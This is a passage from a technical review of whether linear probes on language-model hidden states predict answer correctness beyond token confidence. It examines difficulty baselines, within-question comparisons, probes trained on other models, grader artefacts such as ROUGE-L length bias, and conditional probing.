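But length is only a rough measure of difficulty. The problems came from easy, medium and hard tiers, and the baseline used neither the tier nor the wording. A probe that recognised hard problems by their content would lose little when length was removed. The study also doesn't compare the probe with softmax confidence. Its 95% interval of ±0.008 describes the average over 50 random splits of the same 444 problems, so results on new problems could vary by more than that.

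In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used a stronger baseline. The dataset has 784 questions about three kinds of facts: well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and facts from after the model's training cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62.2% of the questions about the first kind, 33.3% about the second and 19.5% about the third. By the same arithmetic as for history and chemistry, a predictor given only the kind of fact would have an AUROC of 0.68.

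Kazei compared the probe with the best of four baselines. One used the words of the question, and the others used numerical features of the text, with or without the domain and the kind of question. The probe for Qwen3-1.7B was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline overall. It was 3.0 points more accurate on questions about pre-cutoff facts and 2.5 points less accurate on obscure ones. Only the overall lead was robust when Kazei resampled the data, and it is slightly inflated because the probe's score came from the best of 29 layers.

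A probe on the same hidden states did better at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would refuse a question or give a wrong answer, beating the best baseline by 7.4 points. Kazei's explanation is that refusing is something the model does, so its hidden states have to encode it, whereas correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, which the model need not represent.

The results for Llama 3.2 3B were very different. Its correctness probe beat the best baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA, a set of factual questions about more and less popular subjects, and by about 21 on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-1.7B, the margin on PopQA was only 4.4 points. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the margin for the larger Qwen3-4B was within 2 points of the margin for Qwen3-1.7B. The quirks of one dataset don't seem to explain it either, since about 81% of Llama's margin remained when Kazei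 applied the probe to a different dataset without retraining it.

So hidden states can contain far more information about correctness than simple features of the question do. But those features were mostly word counts and handmade measures. A larger model reading the same question could also recognise, for example, that the film it asks about is obscure, so the 25-point margin does not show that the extra signal was specific to Llama.

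### Two answers to the same question

Di Cicco and Kazei, like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, read the hidden state before the model begins its answer. Such a probe gives all sampled answers to a question the same score, so it can only rank questions. To hold difficulty fixed, researchers have to sample several answers to the same question, read the hidden states after the answers diverge, and check whether the probe ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

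Kirin did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. Each logic puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The program that generates the puzzles controls the proof depth, the number of rules one has to apply. Kirin sampled four answers per puzzle and kept those that had not stated a conclusion within 48 tokens. An audit of an earlier test had prompted this precaution.

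On 412 such answers, 45 of them wrong, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 and token confidence reached 0.515. The 95% interval for what the hidden states added to token confidence runs from 0.129 to 0.365. But token confidence leaves out difficulty, and two measures of difficulty, proof depth and prompt length, reached 0.686 by themselves. Adding those two to the baseline cut the hidden states' contribution to 0.073, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.162.

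Kirin had run that check after seeing the result, so a second experiment used 1,164 new puzzles and an analysis fixed in advance. This time the baseline included six properties of each puzzle: its length, its proof depth, its numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct.

| Predictor | AUROC on the second set |
|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | 0.530 |
| Log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
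| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of them | 0.734 |

The hidden states add 0.153 over the log-probabilities alone and 0.053 over the full baseline. The interval for the second figure runs from −0.006 to 0.109, and Kirin calls that result unresolved. It depended on how the computer broke ties when it assigned puzzles to cross-validation folds, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random orderings. The full baseline was generous because it included the correct option, which nobody would know for a new puzzle. Kirin included that option because the hidden states also contain it.

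Comparing answers to the same question gave a clearer result. In 73 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, with an interval from 64% to 83%. The log-probabilities and question features did so 52% of the time. The overall AUROC on this set averages over almost 40,000 pairs, so these 73 could hardly have affected it. When Kirin scored all 237 such pairs with probes that had not been trained on the puzzle being scored, the correct answer scored higher in 71% of them.

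Neither question difficulty nor token confidence can explain this result. The most likely explanation is timing. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the correct one. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the others. Kirin suggests that the model may be reaching a wrong answer too soon in these cases, though the timing analysis was not planned in advance.

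The signal is also visible in the text. A classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to predict correctness from the text, ranked 72% of them correctly. On the first set of puzzles, its overall AUROC was 0.770, compared with the probe's 0.758. Another fine-tuned model, based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, did much worse, so how well the text predicts correctness depends on the model used to read it. Kirin's result therefore supports the claim that the hidden states contain information missing from token confidence, but not the claim that they contain much beyond what is in the visible reasoning.

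Attempts to find the within-question signal elsewhere were inconclusive. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval from 45% to 61%. On a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, with an interval from 46% to 67%. Both intervals include chance (50%), but also effects large enough to be useful.

### Candidate answers and hidden knowledge

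Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, based their definition of a model's knowledge on the within-question comparison. For each question, they take every pair of a correct and a wrong candidate answer and count how often a given score is higher for the correct one:

$$K_q = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

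If there are 2 correct and 8 wrong candidates, there are 16 pairs, and a score that ranks 12 of them correctly has a K of 0.75. K is the AUROC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. They then average K over questions. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal computations has a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

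They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, and another language model graded them. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on answers to other questions. The output scores were the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

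The probe had the highest K for all three models. The 40% gap mentioned earlier is its average relative lead, equivalent to an increase from 0.50 to 0.70. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score was also 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than generating an answer by always choosing the most probable token.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the candidates by hand. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. They regard this as an extreme case of hidden knowledge.

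Adding answers by hand puts two of the three output scores at a disadvantage. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples almost certainly has a low probability, whereas the model did produce the wrong candidates. The two probability scores therefore tend to rank the added answer low. P(True) doesn't have this problem, and the probe beat it too.

Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible function of the output probabilities, but the experiment compared it with only three, none of them trained on correctness labels. The result is still better evidence for the original claim than an ordinary AUROC, because recognising a hard question cannot raise K. However, any difference in wording between right and wrong candidates can still raise it.

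### Whether another model predicts the errors as well

Another way to test for difficulty is to have a second model predict the first one's errors. If Llama can predict Qwen's errors as well as Qwen can, the prediction does not depend on anything specific to Qwen. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using whole language models instead of probes. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict both their own and each other's correctness on MMLU questions.

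When the predictors were given the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's ability to answer more questions correctly, since it scores 83.5% on MMLU and Llama 78.3%. When the predictors were given only the questions, the two were about equally accurate, with 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen in one comparison.

However, that near-tie is weak evidence, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always forecast success would be about 78% accurate.

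Their AUROCs are more informative. They compared Qwen3-8B trained on the graded answers of eight models with versions trained on the graded answers of only one.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Trained on that model only | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.876 |

In the third row, Qwen3-8B predicts its own errors better when it is also trained on the mistakes of other models. Phi-3-mini was not among the eight, so in the last row a predictor that had never seen Phi-3-mini's graded answers did better than one trained on them. In a version of the test that showed only the letter of the answer, removing the answering model's name from the prompt lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

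The predictor trained on eight models was also trained on about eight times as many graded answers as each of the other predictors, which may account for some of its lead. Because its input included the answers, it could also check them against facts from its own training. So the table doesn't show how much of its performance comes from estimating question difficulty and how much from fact-checking, but neither requires access to the hidden states of the model that gave the answer.

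### Probes on other models' hidden states

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made the comparison with probes on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using the hidden states at the last token of the question. To predict whether Qwen would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Qwen's own hidden states and others on the hidden states of Gemma, Llama and a model built for text search, all with Qwen's correctness labels.

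The table shows how much higher the AUROC of the model's own probe was than that of the best external probe, averaged over layers. The first three datasets are factual and the last two are mathematical.

| Model and test questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, all | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Llama, all | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
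| Qwen, all | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
| Gemma, disagreements | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Llama, disagreements | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 | +0.012 |
| Qwen, disagreements | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

On the full test sets, only Gemma's own probe led consistently, and only on factual questions. But Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best external predictor of the other models' success. Gemma may represent questions better than the other models do, which would explain its lead without self-knowledge.

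Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. If Gemma's hidden states contain a signal about Gemma's own success, that signal will also predict Qwen's success most of the time, and the external probe will score well without any information about Qwen. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this agreement was hiding a difference between the probes, so they scored the same probes again only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, each model's own probe had a small but statistically significant lead in all nine factual comparisons, but no significant lead in mathematics.

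They summarise the factual lead as about 5%, which is not five points of AUROC. It is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe covers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}$$

Averaged across layers, the leads in plain AUROC ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. They were close to zero in the early layers, grew towards the later ones, and reached between 0.030 and 0.081 in each model's best layer. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, to the external predictors, seven of the nine layer-averaged leads remained significant.

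### Whether selecting disagreements handicaps the other model

Testing only on questions where the two models disagree puts the external probe at a disadvantage by construction. Suppose models A and B answer 200 questions. Both are right on 80, both are wrong on 80, only A is right on 20, and only B is right on 20. A probe on B's hidden states detects perfectly whether B will succeed, and nothing else. It predicts A's success with an AUROC of 0.80 on the full set, but 0 on the 40 disagreements, because B is right on those exactly when A is wrong.

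On the 40 disagreements, B is right exactly when A is wrong, so the same probe has an AUROC of 0. A probe on A's hidden states that gave random scores would beat it with an AUROC of 0.50, even though those scores contain no information about A. To show that a model's hidden states contain a signal about its own success, the probe on those states should therefore do clearly better than chance on disagreements, as well as better than the other model's probe.

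The probes' AUROCs can be calculated from the published figures. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the model's own probe leads the external probe by 0.034, which is 6.8% of the distance from the external probe's AUROC to a perfect score. That distance is therefore 0.50, so the external probe had an AUROC of about 0.50 and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. Across the nine factual comparisons, the external probes score between 0.48 and 0.56 and the models' own probes between 0.50 and 0.57. In some of these comparisons, the model's own probe is at chance and the external probe is slightly below it. In the best layers, the models' own probes do somewhat better, at 0.53 to 0.59.

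Ashuach and colleagues answer a related objection in an appendix. Disagreements tend to be hard questions, which might change the hidden states in a way that favours a model's own probe. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt all the probes equally, whereas the external ones fell further. But the drops were nearly equal in at least one case, Gemma on TriviaQA, where the same arithmetic gives about 0.22 for the model's own probe and 0.23 for the external one. They also do not address the reversal in the example with A and B, which would itself make the external probe fall further.

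The mathematics results are a better defence, because the researchers selected disagreements in the same way there and the models' own probes gained no advantage. The selection therefore does not produce a lead automatically. The reversal can hurt an external probe only if the other model's hidden states contain a signal about that model's own success. Each of the three models served as both target and outsider, so such a handicap would itself suggest that some of them have model-specific signals on factual questions.

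There is probably some model-specific signal on factual questions, but the lead on disagreements doesn't measure its size. A fairer experiment would use all the questions and compare two probes that predict A's success, one trained on B's hidden states and the other on both A's and B's. The second probe should do better if A's hidden states contain any information about A's success that B's lack.

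### What a matching external baseline shows

If another model's hidden states predict a model's errors as well as its own do, the signal is not exclusive to the model that made the errors, but it may still be in that model's hidden states. In the history and chemistry example, a probe on any competent model could detect the topic and reach an AUROC of 0.74. The topic would still be in the first model's hidden states, and its confidence of 0.9 on every answer would not reflect it. The usual conclusion compares hidden states with the model's own confidence, so it can be true even if every other model has the same information.

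If an external baseline predicts the model's errors as well as the probe does, the probe's success gives no reason to think that the model has special access to its own mistakes. The model may still use the signal that the probe detects. A person who realises that a question is obscure has good reason to doubt their answer, even if anyone else could realise the same thing.

A control experiment by Ashuach and colleagues suggests that, for factual questions, much of the shared signal is how familiar the people and things in the question are. They replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. On the factual datasets, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their original performance above chance, and on MATH they kept 76%. On GSM1K, whose problems use everyday words such as "savings account", they fell to chance. Famous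 subjects are familiar to every model, which would explain why the probes transfer so well. Models also differ in their training data, which could produce the small model-specific remainder.

Ashuach and colleagues' results on full test sets suggest that a customer who can't see a closed model's hidden states could use an open model's instead and predict the closed model's correctness almost as well. The customer would run the open model on the same questions and train a probe on its hidden states, using the closed model's correctness labels. Ashuach and colleagues tested this only on open models of similar size, so it may not hold if the closed model is much more capable than the open one.

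## Visible answer text, grading and benchmark construction

Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but the answers can still differ in visible ways, such as their length or whether they break off mid-sentence. Hidden states reflect such features, so a probe can use them to predict the correctness label. If short answers really are right more often, the probe has learned something about correctness, but a word count might have predicted it equally well. If the grader wrongly fails long answers, the probe may be predicting the grader's errors, which would put even the weak reading of the usual conclusion in doubt.

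### How a probe can learn the grader's errors

To grade free-text answers, many researchers use ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that comes from research on summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and in a reference answer, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has k words, the answer n words and the reference m words, the score is

$$F = \frac{2k}{n + m}$$

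and an answer usually counts as correct if it scores at least 0.3.

Suppose the reference answer for Connecticut's capital is "Hartford". The reply "It's Hartford" scores 2/3 and passes. "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and fails. With a one-word reference, every reply of more than five words fails, right or wrong. Wrong replies can also pass. If the reference is "in the summer of 1969", the reply "in the summer of 1972" scores 0.8.

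For example, suppose a grader marks all the long answers in a set of 400 as wrong. Confidence is either high or low, and it is equally informative for short and long answers.

| Answers | Number | Grader's label | Share with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 100 | 1 | 80% |
| Short and wrong | 100 | 0 | 20% |
| Long and right | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| Long and wrong | 100 | 0 | 20% |

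When answers are scored by whether they are actually correct, confidence has an AUROC of 0.80, and a probe that detects only length has 0.50, which is no better than chance. With the grader's labels, the probe's AUROC is 0.83, because all the answers marked right are short and only a third of those marked wrong are. Confidence drops to 0.70, because the grader marks 80 long, correct, confident answers wrong. The probe therefore beats confidence by 0.13 on the grader's labels without detecting correctness.

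Testing on new questions, or on a new dataset with the same grader, does not expose the problem, because the same bias is still present.

Random grading errors are much less harmful. Suppose that a share α of the answers marked right are really wrong, that a share β of those marked wrong are really right, and that the errors are unrelated to either score once we know whether the answer is right. Then

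$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{graded}} - \tfrac12 = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac12\right)$$

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, an AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.78 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.71. The gap shrinks, but the better score still has the higher AUROC as long as α and β sum to less than 1. A grader can reverse the result only if its errors depend on something correlated with one of the scores, such as answer length.

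### When the grader decides which score wins

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares detection scores under two graders. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three datasets. The researchers graded each answer with ROUGE-L, and again with GPT-4o-mini, which they prompted to judge whether the answer had the right meaning.

The table gives AUROCs on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. Perplexity ranks answers the same way mean log-probability does, so it is a form of softmax confidence. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states vary across sampled answers, and effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions the hidden states occupy.

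| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, GPT-4o-mini | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Effective rank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |

For Llama, effective rank beats softmax confidence by 0.116 when ROUGE-L grades the answers and loses by 0.068 when GPT-4o-mini does. The answers and hidden states are the same in both cases, so the choice of grader alone could determine whether a researcher reports that the hidden states add information.

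Mistral's results show that a bad grader need not favour hidden states. Its softmax confidence fell the furthest, from 0.852 to 0.584, so the lead of effective rank grew slightly, from 0.073 to 0.094. (The paper describes this fall as 45.9%, but it divides by the lower figure. Relative to 0.852, the fall is 31%.)

These hidden-state scores are not trained on correctness labels. A trained probe could be more vulnerable because it is fitted directly to the grader's labels, including any errors.

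GPT-4o-mini seems to be a better grader than ROUGE-L. Three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers and agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" marks, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. That gap would probably be smaller on a random sample, because this one deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed. Both graders marked wrong 96% of the answers that the people judged wrong. Four other automatic metrics, including BERTScore, which compares meanings rather than words, agreed even less with GPT-4o-mini than ROUGE-L did.

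How a benchmark treats refusals can also change the result. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as an error. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that applies one pipeline to 17 datasets, also uses GPT-4o-mini as the grader but excludes refusals. Kazei found that hidden states encode refusal well. If refusals count as errors, a probe could therefore gain AUROC by detecting them, even though any reader can see them in the answer text. Excluding refusals removes this gain.

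### Answer length as a detector

Under GPT-4o-mini's labels, wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. The researchers suggest that a model that has made something up goes on to elaborate, and that one error leads to others. They therefore used answer length as a detector. The AUROCs below are averages over the three datasets, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
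|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

For Mistral, length alone beats softmax confidence by 0.058, so a probe that encoded only length would win the usual comparison, even with the better grader. For Llama, such a probe would lose by 0.113. EigenScore, which appears to measure the model's internal consistency, has a correlation with length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

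Softmax confidence is also related to length. Perplexity correlates with length at 0.84 for Llama and −0.42 for Mistral. A score that correlates with length can still be useful if length predicts errors, but one should compare it with length alone as a predictor before calling it a sign of internal knowledge.

The researchers also duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding facts. Under ROUGE-L, the detector's AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. Repetition raises n in the formula while k stays about the same, so it can turn a pass into a fail.

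GPT-4o-mini may also have a length bias. If it marks too many long answers as incorrect, some of length's ability to predict its labels is also an artefact. The human check doesn't rule this out, because the paper does not report the judge's errors separately for short and long answers.

### Models that write half-finished conclusions

Villuri and colleagues adopted their yes/no design after an experiment in which the models wrote the conclusion of each logical argument themselves. They first graded each conclusion by its keyword overlap with the correct one. In a transfer test, ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted the resulting label with an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.856 for a probe on the hidden states.

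They then replaced the keyword labels with the verdicts of two language models, which agreed on 99–100% of the answers. The share of strictly correct conclusions dropped from 15.7% to 5.5%, so the keyword grader had been passing many bad answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Standard for a correct answer | Text features | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.947 | 0.818 |
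| Lenient | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Adding the hidden states to the text features brought no improvement, because these models fail by writing fragments and half-conclusions, so a reader can often spot a wrong answer without following the argument. Here the visible features predict correctness itself, not just the grader's errors.

The hidden states probably do reflect length and completeness, and the probe losing this comparison is not evidence that they don't. The probe had to find those features among thousands of numbers, with few correct answers to learn from. If a model wrote one conclusion for each of the 600 arguments, a 5.5% rate means only 33 were correct. A classifier given ten well-chosen features can learn much more easily from so few examples.

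Villuri and colleagues conclude that keyword labels create probe signal that persists in transfer tests. The mechanism is sound, since keyword overlap and the hidden state both depend on the answer's surface wording. But the probe still scored 0.818 with the stricter labels, so the keyword labels probably did not create most of its signal. The results are stronger evidence that a probe's AUROC of 0.85 can look impressive until it is compared with the AUROC achieved using ten features of the text.

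Text features do not always win, as the earlier study of reasoning failures showed.

### Ready-made answers

Many datasets supply right and wrong answers instead of having the tested model write its own. Whoever wrote the wrong answers may have left traces in the text that have nothing to do with the tested model. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that such traces explain much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations (fluent but false answers). They tested 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of those methods on eleven other models.

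According to them, four of the datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. Their main evidence is a text baseline with no access to hidden states, which reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one of the four, HaluEval. They define it as

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref the reference answer. TF-IDF turns a text into a list of word counts that gives more weight to rare words, and the cosine measures how similar two such lists are.

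This baseline does not support their interpretation, because it uses the reference answer. Taken literally, the formula gives one number for each pair of answers, so it cannot rank the two answers. If one instead compares each answer with the reference, "Hartford" scores 1 when the reference is "Hartford", and "New Haven" scores 0. The AUROC is then perfect, even though nothing in the wording of "New Haven" shows that it is wrong. The baseline's lower scores on other datasets, such as 0.69 on TruthfulQA, suggest that the actual calculation is more complicated, but any version that uses the reference has this problem. A fair text baseline would receive exactly the same input as the tested model.

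The other results on HaluEval are hard to reconcile with a simple leak. SAPLMA, a probe that reads a single layer, scored only 0.54, while DRIFT, a probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu built from differences between layers, scored 0.96. If any probe could recover the label from the text, both would probably have done well.

Their best evidence is a second run of DRIFT on HaluEval, using answers that the model had written freely. The AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. A high score on ready-made answers may therefore be a poor guide to how well a probe detects a model's own mistakes, as the contrast between two earlier studies of probes had already suggested. But the second run also changed the kind of error, so it does not show that textual traces caused the original score.

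Hussain and Kantarcioglu regard the other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as free of the problem. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Score | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Classifier on log-probability statistics | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT probe | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Variance of hidden states over ten samples | 0.82 | 0.78 |

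On HaluBench, the probes beat the usual confidence score by 0.35 AUROC and average 0.88 across the twelve models. A classifier that used several statistics of the log-probabilities, such as their minimum and slope, closed 0.20 of that gap without any hidden states. The remaining 0.15 could come from information in the hidden states or from features of the answer text. The comparison did not include a text-only classifier, so it cannot separate the two.

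On RAGTruth, which tests whether an answer is faithful to the passages supplied with it, both probes scored slightly below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but their table also includes the 0.78 above and a 0.39 for another method. Some of their tables are also inconsistent with each other. DRIFT's AUROC on a medical dataset is 0.55 in one and 0.89 in another. Still, both probes' failure on RAGTruth shows that the large advantage on HaluBench does not extend to every dataset. A DRIFT probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, far below chance.

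The tested models also probably did not write the answers in these two datasets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu list a single set of labels for each dataset, with exactly 250 passes and 250 fails on HaluBench. Twelve models writing their own answers are unlikely to all produce that balance. If the models only read existing answers, the mean log-probability measures how predictable someone else's text was to them, which is a poor proxy for confidence in their own answers. Premise 2 would then be in doubt too.

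### Where the text stops

Researchers who want a probe to forecast correctness have to cut the text before the answer appears. In earlier versions of his paper, Kirin cut each solution at the words "FINAL ANSWER" and described the test as strictly pre-answer. But an audit showed that 871 of 1,557 parseable solutions to the logic puzzles (56%) stated the correct conclusion before the cut. Almost 90% of the puzzles had at least one such solution. The audit prompted his later test on the first 48 tokens.

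In that test, the probe raised AUROC by about 0.1 over text length and token confidence, but this gain could therefore come from checking a conclusion already written in the text. Such a check is useful for deciding whether to trust a finished solution, but it doesn't predict correctness before the model reaches a conclusion. In some other solutions, the model wrote an empty "FINAL ANSWER" line before it began to reason, so the cut removed the reasoning.

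The cut was worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To hide the answer, Kirin cut each solution at the final-answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. If the correct number is 72, the text of a right solution stops just before the first 72, while a wrong solution that never reaches 72 continues to the final-answer line. The text the probe sees therefore tends to be shorter for right solutions, even if the full solutions are equally long.

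Many of the labels were also wrong. With the original limit of 224 tokens per solution, 60.6% of all solutions counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the parseable solutions were correct. These percentages have different denominators, but a direct count confirms the problem. Of 2,400 solutions to 600 problems, the original procedure marked 747 correct ones as wrong, which is about four in five of all the solutions it marked wrong.

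A probe trained on such labels mostly learns to predict whether the model will finish in time. The baselines on the original GSM8K data fit this explanation, since length features had an AUROC of 0.687 and confidence features only 0.569. Adding hidden states to these two sets of features appeared to raise AUROC by 0.066 (interval 0.021 to 0.112). On 2,000 further problems with corrected labels and a fixed cut, adding them to token confidence and problem features raised AUROC by 0.059, but the interval included zero (−0.039 to 0.156).

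The probe could also choose among candidates by avoiding unfinished answers. On 39 logic puzzles whose four sampled solutions included both right and wrong ones, the probe picked a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only visible features, such as length and whether a final-answer line was present, picked a right one 35 times. In 26 of the 39 puzzles, avoiding solutions without a parseable answer guaranteed a right pick. When Kirin resampled until every candidate had a parseable answer, the probe picked a right solution on 27 of 32 puzzles and the visible-feature selector on 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

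Labelling errors can favour either a probe or a text baseline. On the first set of puzzles, DeBERTa, the fine-tuned text reader, matched the probe when labels were based on the last answer in each solution. The model often keeps writing after it has answered, so Kirin relabelled the solutions by their first answer, which changed 77 of 1,745 labels. DeBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose from 0.758 to 0.777.

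This makes the first set better evidence than it seemed that hidden states hold extra information, although only 29 wrong solutions remained in the test data. On the second set, which used first-answer labels from the start, DeBERTa reached 0.701 and the probe 0.683, so the visible text was enough to match the probe.

### Labels, text baselines and fixed formats

Researchers should improve the labels first, because no baseline can correct for a grader that measures the wrong thing. For free text, the model being tested should have enough tokens to finish, and people or capable models should judge the meaning of each answer. Researchers should then check a sample by hand and report the grader's error rate separately for short and long answers. An overall agreement rate can hide errors that depend on length, and a few of these can distort the comparison more than many random errors.

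A probe should also be compared with a text-only classifier trained on the same labels and folds. The classifier should get the same question and answer as the model, but not the reference answer. It should also be strong, because beating a weak classifier is little evidence that the hidden states hold information beyond the text.

Where the task allows, researchers can fix the answer format, for instance to a single letter or to YES or NO, so that length and completeness cannot vary. Even adding worked examples to the prompt helps. With five of them, the average difference between Llama's effective-rank AUROCs under ROUGE-L grading and under GPT-4o-mini grading fell from 0.127 to 0.029. However, results from a fixed format may not carry over to long answers, where detecting errors is often most useful.

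A fixed format can also move the visible clues from the answer to the question. In the yes/no task of Villuri and colleagues, a probe still reached 0.817 when given only the conclusion without the premises, because many false conclusions sounded implausible by themselves. Their grid task avoids this by using the true end point of one path as the false end point of another, and a probe that saw only the end point scored 0.50 on it.

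## Testing directly for information beyond confidence

To find out whether hidden states add anything to softmax confidence, one can train two predictors of correctness. The first gets only the confidence, and the second gets both the confidence and the probe's score. If the second is better at predicting which new answers are correct, the probe adds information, whether or not the probe alone has a higher AUROC than the confidence alone.

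### With and without the probe

Log loss is a natural measure of the improvement. If a predictor gives an answer an 80% chance of being right, its loss is 0.32 bits when the answer is right and 2.32 bits when it is wrong. AUROC is also worth reporting because most studies use it, but it changes only when the ranking of the answers changes.

Hewitt and colleagues call this comparison conditional probing, and they define what it measures in terms of usable information. If H_𝒱 is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the class 𝒱 can reach, the hidden state h adds

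$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y \mid S) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid S) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid S, h)$$

Subtracting two separate scores gives

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y) - I_{\mathcal V}(S \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid S) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h)$$

The right-hand sides differ only in the last term, where the predictor given the hidden state is also given the confidence in conditional probing but not in the subtraction. The subtraction is therefore positive only if the hidden state alone predicts correctness better than the confidence alone.

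In the earlier example, the probe had a lower AUROC than confidence but still added information. Half of all answers were right. Confidence was 1 for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the probe was 1 for 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

| Predictor has | Lowest log loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.000 |
| The probe's score | 0.971 |
| Confidence | 0.722 |
| Both | 0.703 |

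Subtraction gives 0.722 − 0.971 = −0.249 bits. Conditional probing gives 0.722 − 0.703 = +0.019 bits, which is the information the probe adds beyond the confidence.

The choice of method can also change which layer looks most informative. In RoBERTa, an older twelve-layer language model, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information available from the word itself faded, while the rest lasted into later layers. Similarly, a late layer may have the best correctness probe only because confidence is easier to read there, while a middle layer may hold more information about correctness beyond confidence.

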